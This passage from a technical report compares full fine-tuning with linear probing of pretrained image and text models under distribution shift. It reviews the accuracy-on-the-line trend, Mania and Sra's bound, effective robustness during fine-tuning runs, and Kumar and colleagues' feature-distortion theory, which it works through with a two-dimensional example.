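Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) report the opposite ranking in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K on one of DomainNet's six domains (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches) and tested it on the others. They did this for each domain with seven fine-tuning methods and recorded each model's highest score during training, which appears to be accuracy on the other domains. Full fine-tuning scored highest, at 73% ± 2 points, and linear probing scored lowest, at 61% ±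 5 points. Shifted accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off, with only a slight decline at the end.

Kumar and colleagues also used DomainNet, where the linear probe won by 24 points. Recording peak shifted accuracy favours methods whose shifted accuracy later declines, but this can't explain the reversal by itself. When Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted data, the linear probe still averaged 67.1% over their ten shifts, compared with 61.3% for full fine-tuning.

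The pretrained features are a more likely reason. ImageNet-21K consists mainly of photographs, but five of DomainNet's six domains contain other kinds of images. A linear probe can only use the features that the frozen layers extract from a quick drawing, while full fine-tuning can adapt those layers to drawings. The ImageNet-RIB results fit this explanation, since full fine-tuning hardly changed the average accuracy of the plain ImageNet-21K model.

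The amount of data differed too. The full DomainNet has 586,575 images, or nearly 98,000 per domain on average, while Kumar and colleagues' version has about 20,000 training images. Kumar and colleagues also fitted their probe as a regularised logistic regression, while Li and colleagues trained theirs as one more fine-tuning method with its own learning rate, which may have kept it from reaching its best accuracy. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so how much each contributes is unknown.

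In the same study, models fine-tuned on photographs scored 64% on the other domains, and models fine-tuned on quick drawings scored 72%. This gap doesn't show that photographs make worse training data, because the test sets differ. The test set for models fine-tuned on photographs includes quick drawings, which are very hard, while the test set for models fine-tuned on quick drawings leaves them out. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, measured zero-shot CLIP at 12.1% on quick drawings and 80.5% on photographs.

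### Conditions for a loss

Full fine-tuning is most likely to do worse than frozen features when the pretrained features already suit the shifted images, those images differ a lot from the target data, and the target dataset is small. The evidence for these three conditions is uneven.

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of feature quality on Living-17 by changing the pretrained model. With MoCo-v2 features, the linear probe was 82% accurate under shift and full fine-tuning was 78% accurate. With a model from the earlier MoCo-v1 method, which was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, the probe fell 16 points to 66%, while full fine-tuning fell only 7 points to 71%. This is one dataset and two pretrained models, but the ranking reversed even though the task and the shift stayed the same.

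The contrast between ImageNet-21K and LAION-2B showed that accuracy before fine-tuning is not a sufficient measure of quality in this sense. More pretraining data can also make a fine-tuned model more robust, as Ramanujan and colleagues found on WILDS in an earlier study that Hwang and colleagues cite.

The broadest evidence on the size of the shift comes from Son and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, including house numbers, camera-trap photographs, textures and tumour tissue. They measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet with an image component and a text component. The image component uses a model calibrated on ImageNet to score how unusual the dataset's images are. The text component is the total probability CLIP assigns to the dataset's own class names when ImageNet's class names are also options.

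The average of the two components correlated at −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning. The text component alone correlated at −0.61 and the image component alone at only −0.10, so unfamiliar classes predicted poor performance much better than unfamiliar-looking images did. On the most distant datasets, every method that updated the whole model did worse than zero-shot CLIP, including CLIP-DCA, Son and colleagues' proposed method. Methods that train only a small number of added weights gained one or two points there. However, most of the 33 datasets have different classes from ImageNet, so many of these losses are on other tasks and are not drops in shifted accuracy as defined here.

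Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between datasets by how much one dataset's features and labels must change to match another's. The further a fine-tuning set was from ImageNet, the lower the model's ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.77 for full fine-tuning. These correlations come from a handful of fine-tuning sets, and distance didn't consistently predict accuracy on the shifted sets.

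The test images' distance from the pretraining data matters as well as their distance from the target data, so the latter may not be enough to predict the effect of fine-tuning. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images in LAION with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression that ImageNet-C adds artificially. When pretraining has already covered the test images in this way, fine-tuning can destroy features that are useful on them. If the test images are new to the pretrained model too, its frozen features have no special advantage on them.

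Two further experiments by Hwang and colleagues give the clearest support for the third condition, a small target dataset. In the first, they fine-tuned on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which cover all 1,000 classes and contain ordinary photographs, so neither missing classes nor unusual styles could cause a loss. The LAION-2B model still lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R and 16.2 on ImageNetV2, while the model pretrained only on ImageNet gained slightly on both. Across the five familiar shifted sets, the LAION-2B model lost 26 points on average, compared with 4.8 for Wortsman and colleagues' model after fine-tuning on the full training set, though the two studies also used different models and recipes.

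The other experiment varied the number of training images. A LAION-2B CLIP model fine-tuned on only a few ImageNet images per class became less accurate than its zero-shot version on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but both accuracies recovered as the number of images grew. Changing the learning rate or the length of training didn't remove the effect. In contrast, the shifted accuracy of classifiers pretrained on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K declined gradually as the fine-tuning set grew. More target data therefore protects web-trained models in particular.

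The variety of the fine-tuning data can matter as well as its quantity. Son and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet after partly training it to forget certain visual styles. Fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy on the 33 datasets from 45.5% to 43.6%. When they added 595,000 captioned web images to the fine-tuning data, the average rose to 49.0%.

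## Why one training run leaves the trend that many models follow

Among ordinary ImageNet models, accuracy under distribution shift rises so regularly with in-distribution accuracy that one can be predicted from the other. Within a single fine-tuning run, the two can move in opposite directions, as CLIP's did on sketches and renditions. Both findings can hold because they concern different sets of models. The trend describes models trained from random weights on ImageNet alone. The checkpoints from a fine-tuning run are copies of one model at successive stages of training, and that model started from weights learned on other data.

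### Why ordinary models lie near a line

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) proved that models' accuracies on two test sets must lie near a line if the models make similar predictions and the test sets are close in a sense that depends on those predictions.

The dominance probability measures how similar two models are. It is the fraction of examples that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Suppose model A classifies 60 of 100 images correctly and model B classifies 70 correctly. If their mistakes were independent, B would be wrong on 30% of the 60 images that A gets right, and the dominance probability would be 18%. If B gets 57 of those 60 right, it is 3%. If B gets all 60 right, it is zero. A set of models is "ordered" if every pair has a dominance probability of zero.

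Real models come fairly close to this. Among 66 ImageNet models, every pair had a dominance probability below 9%, and 76% of pairs were below 5%. A more accurate model gets right most of the images that a weaker one does, plus some harder ones. The models therefore largely share one ranking of images from easy to hard.

The closeness condition looks at three models at a time. Each image produces one of eight patterns of right and wrong answers. Two of them, all right and all wrong, don't matter, because a change in how common they are moves all three shifted accuracies by the same amount. Each of the other six patterns has a share p of the original test set and a share q of the shifted one, and the condition is

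(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

The test sets are closer when the four constants are smaller. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the 66 models give 274,560 patterns, all of which fit with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. So a pattern that covers 10% of ImageNet can cover between 6.4% and 14.6% of ImageNetV2.

Three ordered models with ImageNet accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% show how the conditions work together. All three models get the easiest 60% of images right. The two better models also get the next 10% right, and only the best model gets the 10% after that. Under a shift, each of these 10% bands can grow or shrink. If both change by the same factor, the shifted accuracies rise in equal steps and the three points lie exactly on a line. Closeness limits how much the two factors can differ, which limits how far the middle model can be from the line through the other two.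 For ordered models with accuracies μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃, that distance r satisfies

r ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂)(μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + [1 + max(μ₃ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁)]ν₂.

With the ImageNetV2 constants, the three terms are 3.45, 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points, so the middle model can be at most about 5.5 points off the line.

Mania and Sra also constructed examples showing that neither condition is enough alone. The models in the table start with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%.

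| Predictions | Test sets | Shifted accuracies (%) | Middle model's distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Not close | 50, 90, 90 | 20 points |
| Independent mistakes | As close as ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 64.6, 57.3, 82.6 | 16.3 points |
| Ordered | As close as ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | Any that the conditions allow | At most 5.5 points |

With independent mistakes, the middle model becomes the worst of the three, although the test sets are no further apart than the real ones.

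Actual models are only approximately ordered. Allowing dominance probabilities of up to 5% raises the bound from 5.5 to 8.4 points. That bound falls to 4.2 points if the line passes between the plotted models instead of through the outer two. The real fit is much tighter, since on the probit scale none of the 66 models was more than about one point from the fitted curve. The proof therefore explains why there is a trend but not why it is so narrow, and Mania and Sra leave open why models make similar predictions.

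Mania and Sra's result narrows down why a model might be far from the trend, because at least one of their conditions must fail for that model. Either the model correctly classifies a group of images that is much more common in the shifted set, or its predictions are unlike those of other models. They guessed that CLIP's predictions were unlike those of earlier models, but they didn't test this.

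### The path of a fine-tuning run

Andreassen and colleagues tracked individual runs, measuring in-distribution and shifted accuracy after every epoch (one pass through the training data). In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned six ImageNet-pretrained networks, from AlexNet to a Wide-ResNet, on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted set. In another, they fine-tuned JFT-pretrained BiT models on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. They also trained networks from random weights for comparison.

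The randomly initialised networks stayed near the reference trend throughout training. Halfway through training, such a network has about the same accuracy on shifted data as a fully trained model with the same in-distribution accuracy, so incomplete training alone does not put a model above the trend.

The pretrained networks began near the trend, since a new head with random weights does little better than guessing. But their effective robustness then rose to a peak and declined, while both accuracies kept improving. By the end of training, the effective robustness had disappeared on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. The same BiT run that lost it on ImageNetV2 kept part of it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and Andreassen and colleagues could not explain the difference. The rise and decline appeared with several learning rates and two loss functions.

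More pretraining data generally gave a higher peak. With random samples of JFT, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 rose with sample size up to about 32 million images and then levelled off, possibly because every model had the same number of pretraining steps. Training on narrower data between pretraining and fine-tuning lowered the peak. A BiT model trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet peaked about one point lower during CIFAR-10 training than one that skipped ImageNet.

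Part of the peak comes from the definition of effective robustness. By the fit given earlier, a classifier that lost no accuracy under the shift to ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of 5.4 points at an ImageNet accuracy of 20%, 12.9 points at 60% and 7.7 points at 90%. Even a perfectly robust model would therefore seem to gain robustness and then lose it as its accuracy rose. To correct for this, Andreassen and colleagues divided each model's effective robustness by that of a perfectly robust model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The early rise mostly disappeared, leaving a slow decline over most of the run.

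The same correction applies to the CLIP results on ImageNetV2. Zero-shot CLIP's 5.8-point lead is about half the 11.9-point lead that a perfectly robust model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have. The share falls to 3% for the linear probe and to slightly below zero for full fine-tuning, so the curve's shape does not explain CLIP's loss of effective robustness.

Like CLIP's linear probe, other pretrained models lost their lead with frozen features. In the ImageNet experiments, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the heads of the pretrained BiT models, which this report calls linear probing. For the six networks on CIFAR-10, training only the head gave about the same rise and decline as training every weight.

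### Which condition fails

To find out which of Mania and Sra's conditions fails, Andreassen and colleagues compared the ordinary ImageNet models with four others: a large BiT model at its peak, the same model at the end of training, zero-shot CLIP, and CLIP with a linear probe. The CLIP model was smaller than the one in the earlier tables.

The test sets remained close, since 99.8% of the three-model patterns still fell within Mania and Sra's limits when the four models were included. But the similarity condition failed, because BiT at its peak and zero-shot CLIP had higher dominance probabilities than the ordinary models had among themselves. By the end of training, BiT's dominance probabilities were similar to those of ordinary models, and it had also lost most of its lead on ImageNetV2.

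However, a high dominance probability could have a trivial cause. Consider a classifier that picks at random, for each image, between the answers of two ordinary models with ImageNet accuracies of 10% and 90%. It scores 50% on ImageNet and about 44.9% on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicts 38.0%. Its effective robustness is therefore 6.9 points, more than zero-shot CLIP's, even though all its answers come from the two ordinary models. Suppose also that each ordinary model correctly classifies every image that less accurate ones do. The mixture's dominance probability against an ordinary model with 60% accuracy is then 15%, because it gets half of the 30% of images that the 90% model classifies correctly and the 60% model doesn't. Andreassen and colleagues describe such mixtures and note that they have little practical use, because none can combine high effective robustness with high accuracy.

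A mixture of ordinary models cannot correctly classify an image that all of them get wrong, so those images are a useful test. All the ordinary models in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, or about 2,400 of 50,000. BiT at its peak got 237 of these right, about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get two or three right. BiT's 237 images came from 198 classes, with no more than three from any class. Andreassen and colleagues looked through them and found no pattern.

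These images make up less than 0.5% of the test set, too few to explain a lead of several points. But they are evidence that the pretrained models have learned something that ordinary models haven't. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that images rank differently in difficulty for pretrained models, with some easier because pretraining covered material that ImageNet lacks. On this account, further training on ImageNet brings a model's ranking closer to the one that ordinary models share.

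CLIP with a linear probe fits this account less well. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about zero, compared with about one point for BiT at the end of training, yet its average dominance probability was slightly higher than BiT's. It was back on the trend but still made unusual predictions. This is consistent with Mania and Sra, who showed that similar predictions and close test sets are enough to produce a line, not that every model on the line must make similar predictions. A model can get different images right than other models do and still fall on the line. Unusual predictions alone therefore don't make a model robust, and a model that returns to the trend hasn't necessarily become like the others.

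The reason may be that the probe left CLIP's features unchanged. That can't be the whole explanation, because BiT's features were also frozen and its predictions did become more ordinary. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that CLIP's text supervision or contrastive loss could also contribute.

### Many runs from one pretrained model

Developers often fine-tune the same pretrained model many times with different settings and keep the best result. These runs produce different final models, which form a third group alongside the ordinary models that define the reference trend and the checkpoints from a single run.

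Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in the settings for fine-tuning CLIP could change robustness substantially, and that they couldn't tell from accuracy on the target data which settings were best under shift. More aggressive fine-tuning, such as using a higher learning rate, raised accuracy more on the target data but could greatly reduce it under shift. Two runs can therefore have equally good validation accuracy but quite different accuracy on sketches.

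Other kinds of variation between runs can produce an orderly trend. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fitted many linear probes to one CLIP model, varying the random starting head, the order of the training data or which 10% of the data was used. It also varied the number of epochs to get a range of accuracies. On most of the shifts tested, the probes' in-distribution and shifted accuracies lay close to a line.

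The study mainly examined agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. An earlier paper, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), found that when neural networks' accuracies follow a line under a shift, the agreement rates of pairs of networks follow nearly the same line. Because measuring agreement requires no labels, researchers can find the line from unlabelled images and use it to estimate accuracy under the shift.

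For probes on one CLIP model, this worked reliably only if each probe started from a different random head. When only the order or choice of training data differed, the probes were less accurate on shifted images than on ordinary ones but agreed almost as often, because they made the same mistakes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error in estimated accuracy, relative to the true accuracy, was 15% with random heads and 36% to 37% when only the data order or choice varied. The contrast was weaker in fully fine-tuned models, whose weights had more room to diverge.

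Models from one starting point can therefore be very similar and form their own line, which need not match the reference trend. The probe results may be regular, and the results that Wortsman and colleagues describe scattered, because the experiments varied different things. Random heads and data order don't alter frozen features, whereas a higher learning rate in full fine-tuning can move the features much further from their pretrained state. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of variation on the same model and shifts.

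Different pretrained models can also follow the same accuracy trend. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* fine-tuned language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families on question answering and text classification, and all of them followed a single trend on each shift. Vision models with different pretraining data often follow different trends. The paper suggests that this is because the text collections used for pretraining were more alike than the image collections, but it didn't test this.

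### Pretrained models that keep their lead

Fine-tuned models don't always return to the trend of models trained from scratch. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied iWildCam, a WILDS dataset of camera-trap photographs with 182 classes of animal. The in-distribution test images were taken by the same cameras as the training images but on different days, and the shifted images were taken by other cameras. The score is macro F1, which penalizes both missed animals and false identifications and weights rare and common species equally.

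On iWildCam, models trained from scratch follow one line and models pretrained on ImageNet follow a higher one. Ramanujan and colleagues checked whether the pretrained models drifted from their line during 12 epochs of fine-tuning. At each epoch, the models were scattered around the line, with no consistent drift. Andreassen and colleagues, by contrast, saw a steady loss of robustness on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. Their CIFAR-10 runs lasted at least 100 epochs, so the iWildCam models might also have drifted with longer training, but the distribution shifts are also very different.

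The content of the pretraining images mattered surprisingly little. Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 object classes gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 animal classes, although the task was to recognise animals. Even pretraining on computer-generated fractals gave some advantage over training from scratch. The number of images mattered more. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave no clear advantage, but 25,000 gave a substantial one, even though iWildCam's own training set has about 130,000.

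These results make it harder to attribute every lead to pretraining images that resemble the shifted ones, since fractals don't look like wildlife at a new camera site. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that a varied set of classes helps a network learn features that stay useful when conditions change. But more data didn't keep raising the line. In preliminary tests, fine-tuned CLIP models, including some pretrained on 400 million images, fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million.

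The two lines don't appear in every WILDS dataset either. On FMoW, the satellite dataset, pretraining didn't put fine-tuned models on a separate line, and in DomainNet it did so for only some pairs of domains. Ramanujan and colleagues could not identify which property of a shift determines whether the lines separate.

### What a return to the trend leaves unexplained

A pretrained model has learned from data outside the reference dataset, so its predictions differ from those of ordinary models and its shifted accuracy can be higher than the trend predicts. Fine-tuning it on the reference dataset often makes it more like the ordinary models, at least in its overall accuracies. Its shifted accuracy can still rise during fine-tuning, but by less than in an ordinary model with the same in-distribution gain, as happened with CLIP on ImageNetV2.

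A model that moves towards the trend can still become more accurate on shifted data, depending partly on the size of its lead. On ImageNetV2, CLIP's lead of about six points was smaller than the 12-point rise along the trend, so the model could lose its whole lead and still improve. On ImageNet-R, zero-shot CLIP was 51 points ahead of a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. It already scored 89%, so it could gain at most 11 points and could not have lost most of its lead without becoming less accurate.

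But the trend only summarizes other models' results and doesn't affect how a model trains. It doesn't explain why learning from photographs should make a network misclassify a painting it used to classify correctly, or why full fine-tuning reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A much more than the linear probe did. Explaining that difference requires looking at how training changes the features.

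## The feature-distortion argument

Kumar and colleagues propose a reason why full fine-tuning can reduce accuracy under distribution shift more than linear probing does. Fine-tuning changes the features of images that resemble the training data more than it changes the features of other images. The head learns at the same time, so it fits the changed features well and the less changed ones badly. They call this uneven change feature distortion. They proved that it causes errors in a network with only two linear layers, which is simple enough to analyze by hand.

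### How two linear layers train together

The model is

f(x) = vᵀBx,

where x is an input of d numbers, B is a k × d matrix that turns it into k features, and v is a head with one weight per feature. The output is a single number instead of a set of class scores. Each training input xᵢ has a target yᵢ, and the loss is the sum of squared errors, Σᵢ rᵢ², with rᵢ = vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

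dB/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ and dv/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ B xᵢ.

Full fine-tuning follows both equations. A linear probe follows only the second and keeps B at its pretrained value, B₀.

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for all i, then multiplying the first equation by u makes every term on its right-hand side zero. Bu therefore keeps its pretrained value, B₀u, however long training lasts. Along directions in the span of the training inputs, B can change as long as errors remain.

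In this model, the prediction for an input u from a wholly unseen direction is vᵀB₀u. Fine-tuning can change it only by changing the head, v.

The head can't change independently of the features. By the second equation, vvᵀ changes at the rate −2 Σᵢ rᵢ (Bxᵢvᵀ + vxᵢᵀBᵀ). By the first, BBᵀ changes at exactly the same rate. At every moment of training, therefore,

vvᵀ − BBᵀ = v₀v₀ᵀ − B₀B₀ᵀ,

where v₀ is the starting head. A head that starts small and grows must come with features that grow too, and they grow only along the training directions. The features in unseen directions stay as they were, so a head that suits one group no longer suits the other.

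### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the correct output is their sum, so the true weights are w = (1, 1). The model has one feature, B = (b₁, b₂), and pretraining has found the ideal one, B₀ = (0.707, 0.707), which points the same way as w. The training data lie only along the first axis, so a single example, the input (1, 0) with target 1, can represent them all. The shifted data also include inputs along the second axis, such as (0, 1), whose correct output is 1.

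Linear probing solves 0.707v = 1, which gives v = 1.414. The prediction for (0, 1) is then 1.414 × 0.707 = 1, which is correct, as are the predictions for all other inputs.

Full fine-tuning from v = 0 also fits the training example. Since b₂ stays at 0.707, the conserved quantity reduces to v² − b₁² = −0.5, and training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + 0.5v² − 1 = 0, so v² = 0.781. The model ends with v = 0.884 and B = (1.132, 0.707). It predicts 1 for (1, 0), as it should, and 0.62 for (0, 1).

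The correct head weight is now 0.884 for the changed part of the feature and still 1.414 for the unchanged part. Using the probe's head with the fine-tuned feature would correct the prediction on the second axis but raise the prediction on the first to 1.60.

The result depends on where the head starts:

| Starting head | Final head | Final B | Prediction for (0, 1), where 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
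| −1.414 | −1.414 | (−0.707, 0.707) | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.132 | (0.884, 0.707) | 0.80 |
| 1.414, from the probe | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.941 | (0.515, 0.707) | 1.37 |

Nothing moves when fine-tuning starts from the probed head, because the training error is already zero. Starting from a head of 2, which is too large, leaves an error of 0.37 on the second axis, almost the same as the 0.38 left by starting from a head of zero. But b₁ moves by only 0.19 from a head of 2, compared with 0.42 from a head of zero. The amount of feature movement therefore doesn't determine the error under distribution shift by itself.

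Stopping early wouldn't help the run that starts at zero. Its head rises steadily to 0.884, so its prediction for (0, 1) climbs from 0 to 0.62 and never reaches 1.

Predicting 0.62 instead of 1 is an error in regression, but a classifier might still choose the right class. If the task were only to tell whether the sum of the coordinates is positive, the fine-tuned model would use the weights (1, 0.62) instead of (1, 1). The two dividing lines differ by 13 degrees, so the model would misclassify about 7% of inputs spread evenly over all directions.

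### The general bound

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 extends the example to any number of dimensions and features. It gives a minimum for the shifted error of full fine-tuning that holds at every moment of training:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖)/(1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

The misalignment of the starting head enters through φ, where

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|

and v* is the ideal head. The next table explains the other quantities and gives their values for the run that started from a head of zero. It assumes shifted inputs whose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1.

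| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Mean squared error on the shifted inputs | 0.14 after training |
| σ | Smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the shifted inputs; above zero only if they vary in every direction | 1 |
| c | Cosine of the largest angle between the directions the pretrained features respond to and the directions absent from training | 0.707 |
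| k | Number of features | 1 |
| ‖w‖ | Length of the true weight vector | 1.414 |
| φ | Misalignment of the starting head | 2 |
| ε | Upper limit on the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones, ignoring rotations | 0 |

The bound is 0.24, and the actual root error is 0.375. With a starting head of 1, the bound is 0.17 and the error is 0.20.

The proof shows that fine-tuning from a misaligned head can't be accurate in both the training directions and the unseen ones. The features don't change in the unseen directions, so accurate predictions there require a head close to v*. But if the head moves close to v* from a misaligned start, the conserved quantity requires a matching change in the features along the training directions, which makes the predictions there wrong. In the example, if the head grew from 0 to 1.414, b₁ would be 1.58, and the prediction for the training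 input would be 2.24 instead of 1. The shifted data include both kinds of direction, so fine-tuning must make errors on them.

The bound is more useful for showing which factors matter than for its numerical values. Its proof drops constant factors, and the √k makes it very weak for realistic models. For example, the part before ε is at most 0.009 for a model with 768 features (as in the best CLIP model of 2021), a true weight vector of length 1 and a head that starts at zero, even with the most favourable angle. Ignoring the dropped constants, pretrained features that are off by 1% would make the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

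The bound also misses some errors. Because φ compares squares, it is 0 for a head with the right size but the wrong sign, even though such a head gave the worst prediction in the example.

ε has a minus sign, so worse pretrained features lower the guaranteed error. Kumar and colleagues explain that this is because errors in the features and errors from fine-tuning can cancel. In the example, this happens if pretraining finds (0.6, 0.8) instead of the ideal feature. For (0, 1), where the correct value is 1, a probe then predicts 1.33 and fine-tuning from zero predicts 0.73, which is closer. If pretraining finds (0.8, 0.6), which is equally far from ideal, the probe is closer, predicting 0.75 while fine-tuning predicts 0.51. Kumar and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely in practice, but their proof can't rule it out.

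As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's error on shifted data becomes vanishingly small relative to that of full fine-tuning, no matter when fine-tuning stops. On in-distribution data, full fine-tuning does better if the features are imperfect and the training inputs vary in more than k directions. A probe generally can't fit such data exactly because it can only combine the k features it has, while full fine-tuning can adjust the features until they fit. The theory therefore yields the same tradeoff that Kumar and colleagues measured on average over their ten shifts.

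These results depend on five premises:

- The pretrained features are good, meaning that they are close to features from which one head could predict both the training and the shifted data.
- The shifted inputs contain directions that the training inputs lack.
- The starting head is misaligned, as a random or zero head almost always is.
- Both layers are linear.
- The loss is squared error, and training follows its gradient in very small steps.

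The second premise can't hold literally for pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images are more than enough to span that many directions. In a footnote, Kumar and colleagues suggest applying the premise to a linear approximation of the network instead. For small changes to its weights, a deep network behaves like a linear model with one input dimension per weight, and there are usually far more weights than directions in the training data. They leave extending their proof to that setting for later work. Their slides also list deep non-linear networks and classification among the open questions.

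### Tests on real networks

Since the proof doesn't cover deep networks, Kumar and colleagues tested its predictions on them. One prediction is that fine-tuning moves the features of in-distribution images further than those of shifted images. They tested this on Living-17, where the shifted images show new subtypes of the same animals, by measuring the Euclidean distance between each image's ResNet-50 features before and after fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 (±0.0001) for in-distribution images and 0.0167 (±0.0001) for shifted ones.

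The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small. The features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of in-distribution images, whereas in the linear model the features of an input that had nothing in common with the training data wouldn't move at all. Shifted images shouldn't be expected to be that different, since a photograph of a brown bear has a lot in common with a photograph of a black bear.

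The linear model gives a rough estimate of how much of an input lies outside the training directions if its features move 89% as far. Suppose all inputs have the same length and fine-tuning changes the features equally along all training directions. Such an input then has 89% of its length in the training directions and, by Pythagoras, 46% outside them. A component that large could cause a serious error. But the averages are equally consistent with a network in which the feature changes are too slightly uneven to matter, so they are weak evidence for the mechanism.

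Euclidean distance is also an imperfect measure of feature distortion. If training rotated every feature vector in the same way, each would move, but a head rotated to match would give the same predictions as before. The theory's comparison of feature extractors excludes such rotations, but the measured distances include them.

If full fine-tuning did worse under shift only because it overfitted the training data, stopping it at the right moment should close the gap with the linear probe. But when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, the probe was still nearly six points ahead. This is evidence against simple overfitting, but it doesn't show that distortion is the cause, since any other harm that began early in training would produce the same result.

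The theory also implies that full fine-tuning should lose its disadvantage under shift when the pretrained features are poor. On Living-17, replacing MoCo-v2 with the weaker MoCo-v1 had this effect. Full fine-tuning was then ahead in-distribution too, by 96% to 92%, which suggests that the MoCo-v1 features did not suit even the training task. This test is the most informative because the theory predicts when the ranking should change. But other explanations that assume good pretrained features would predict the same reversal, since fine-tuning can do little damage to features that are already poor.

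Fine-tuning keeps most of the benefit of pretraining, even if it distorts the features. According to Kumar and colleagues' slides, a ResNet-50 trained on Living-17 from random weights reached 58.2% accuracy under distribution shift. A linear probe on MoCo-v2 features scored 24 points higher, and full fine-tuning kept about four-fifths of that gain.

The last prediction is that features should move less when fine-tuning starts from a better head. Kumar and colleagues fitted a linear probe, then fine-tuned the whole model from the probed head, a procedure they call LP-FT. The features moved by 0.0011 in-distribution and 0.0009 under shift, less than a fifteenth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning.

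### Head size as a second cause of small movement

According to the theory, LP-FT changes the features little because the head is already nearly right when fine-tuning starts. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, argue that the size of the probed head's weights also matters. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes to its weights. This lets them study a deep classifier without assuming that its layers are linear.

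Under this approximation, fine-tuning changes the features of an input x by

η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) Hᵀδᵢ,

where η is the learning rate and H is the starting head, a matrix with one row per class. The vector δᵢ is the correct label for training example i (1 for the right class and 0 for the others) minus the predicted probabilities. K(x, xᵢ) is a matrix that measures how strongly a weight change made for xᵢ also affects the features of x.

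When the feature extractor is linear, K is zero for any x orthogonal to the training inputs, so the formula reproduces Kumar and colleagues' result that the features of such inputs don't change. In a deep network, K can be large for a shifted image whose features depend on many of the same weights as those of the training images. That would explain why the shifted images' features on Living-17 moved nearly as far as the others.

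The formula also shows why the features move less with a probed head. The head's predictions are more accurate, so the δᵢ are smaller. Cross-entropy loss, the −log loss used for classification, never makes them exactly zero, so the features still move a little in LP-FT, although they didn't move at all in the two-dimensional example.

A larger H might seem to increase the movement, since it multiplies the sum. But the features affect the class scores through H too, so the part of the score change that comes from the features grows with the square of H. With a large head, a small movement of the features is enough to correct the scores. In the simplest case, with one output, one feature and one training example, correcting the score by an amount g moves the feature by

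gKh/(P + Kh²),

where h is the head's weight and P is the share of the correction that the head's own weights supply. When h is large, doubling it roughly halves the movement. When h is close to zero, the movement is small for the opposite reason: the head supplies nearly all of the correction.

Tomihari and Sato tested this on language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a pretrained text model. On CB, a small dataset for judging whether one statement follows from another, the head's norm (the overall size of its weights) started at 0.95. It was 0.96 after full fine-tuning and 24.8 after linear probing. On RTE, a similar dataset, probing raised it from 0.78 to 31.0. The norm grows during probing because of the cross-entropy loss. Once most examples are classified correctly, larger scores reduce the loss further, and only the head can change to produce them.

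They then rescaled the head before fine-tuning and measured how far the features moved on a shifted sentiment dataset. The features almost always moved less with a larger head, whether or not the head came from a probe. At the same head size, they still moved less with the probed head, so the head's accuracy and size both affect the movement.

Their third factor is the learning rate, which is usually lower in LP-FT than in ordinary fine-tuning. A lower rate reduces movement whatever the starting head, so LP-FT's small movement on Living-17 is at most partial evidence that a good head prevents distortion.

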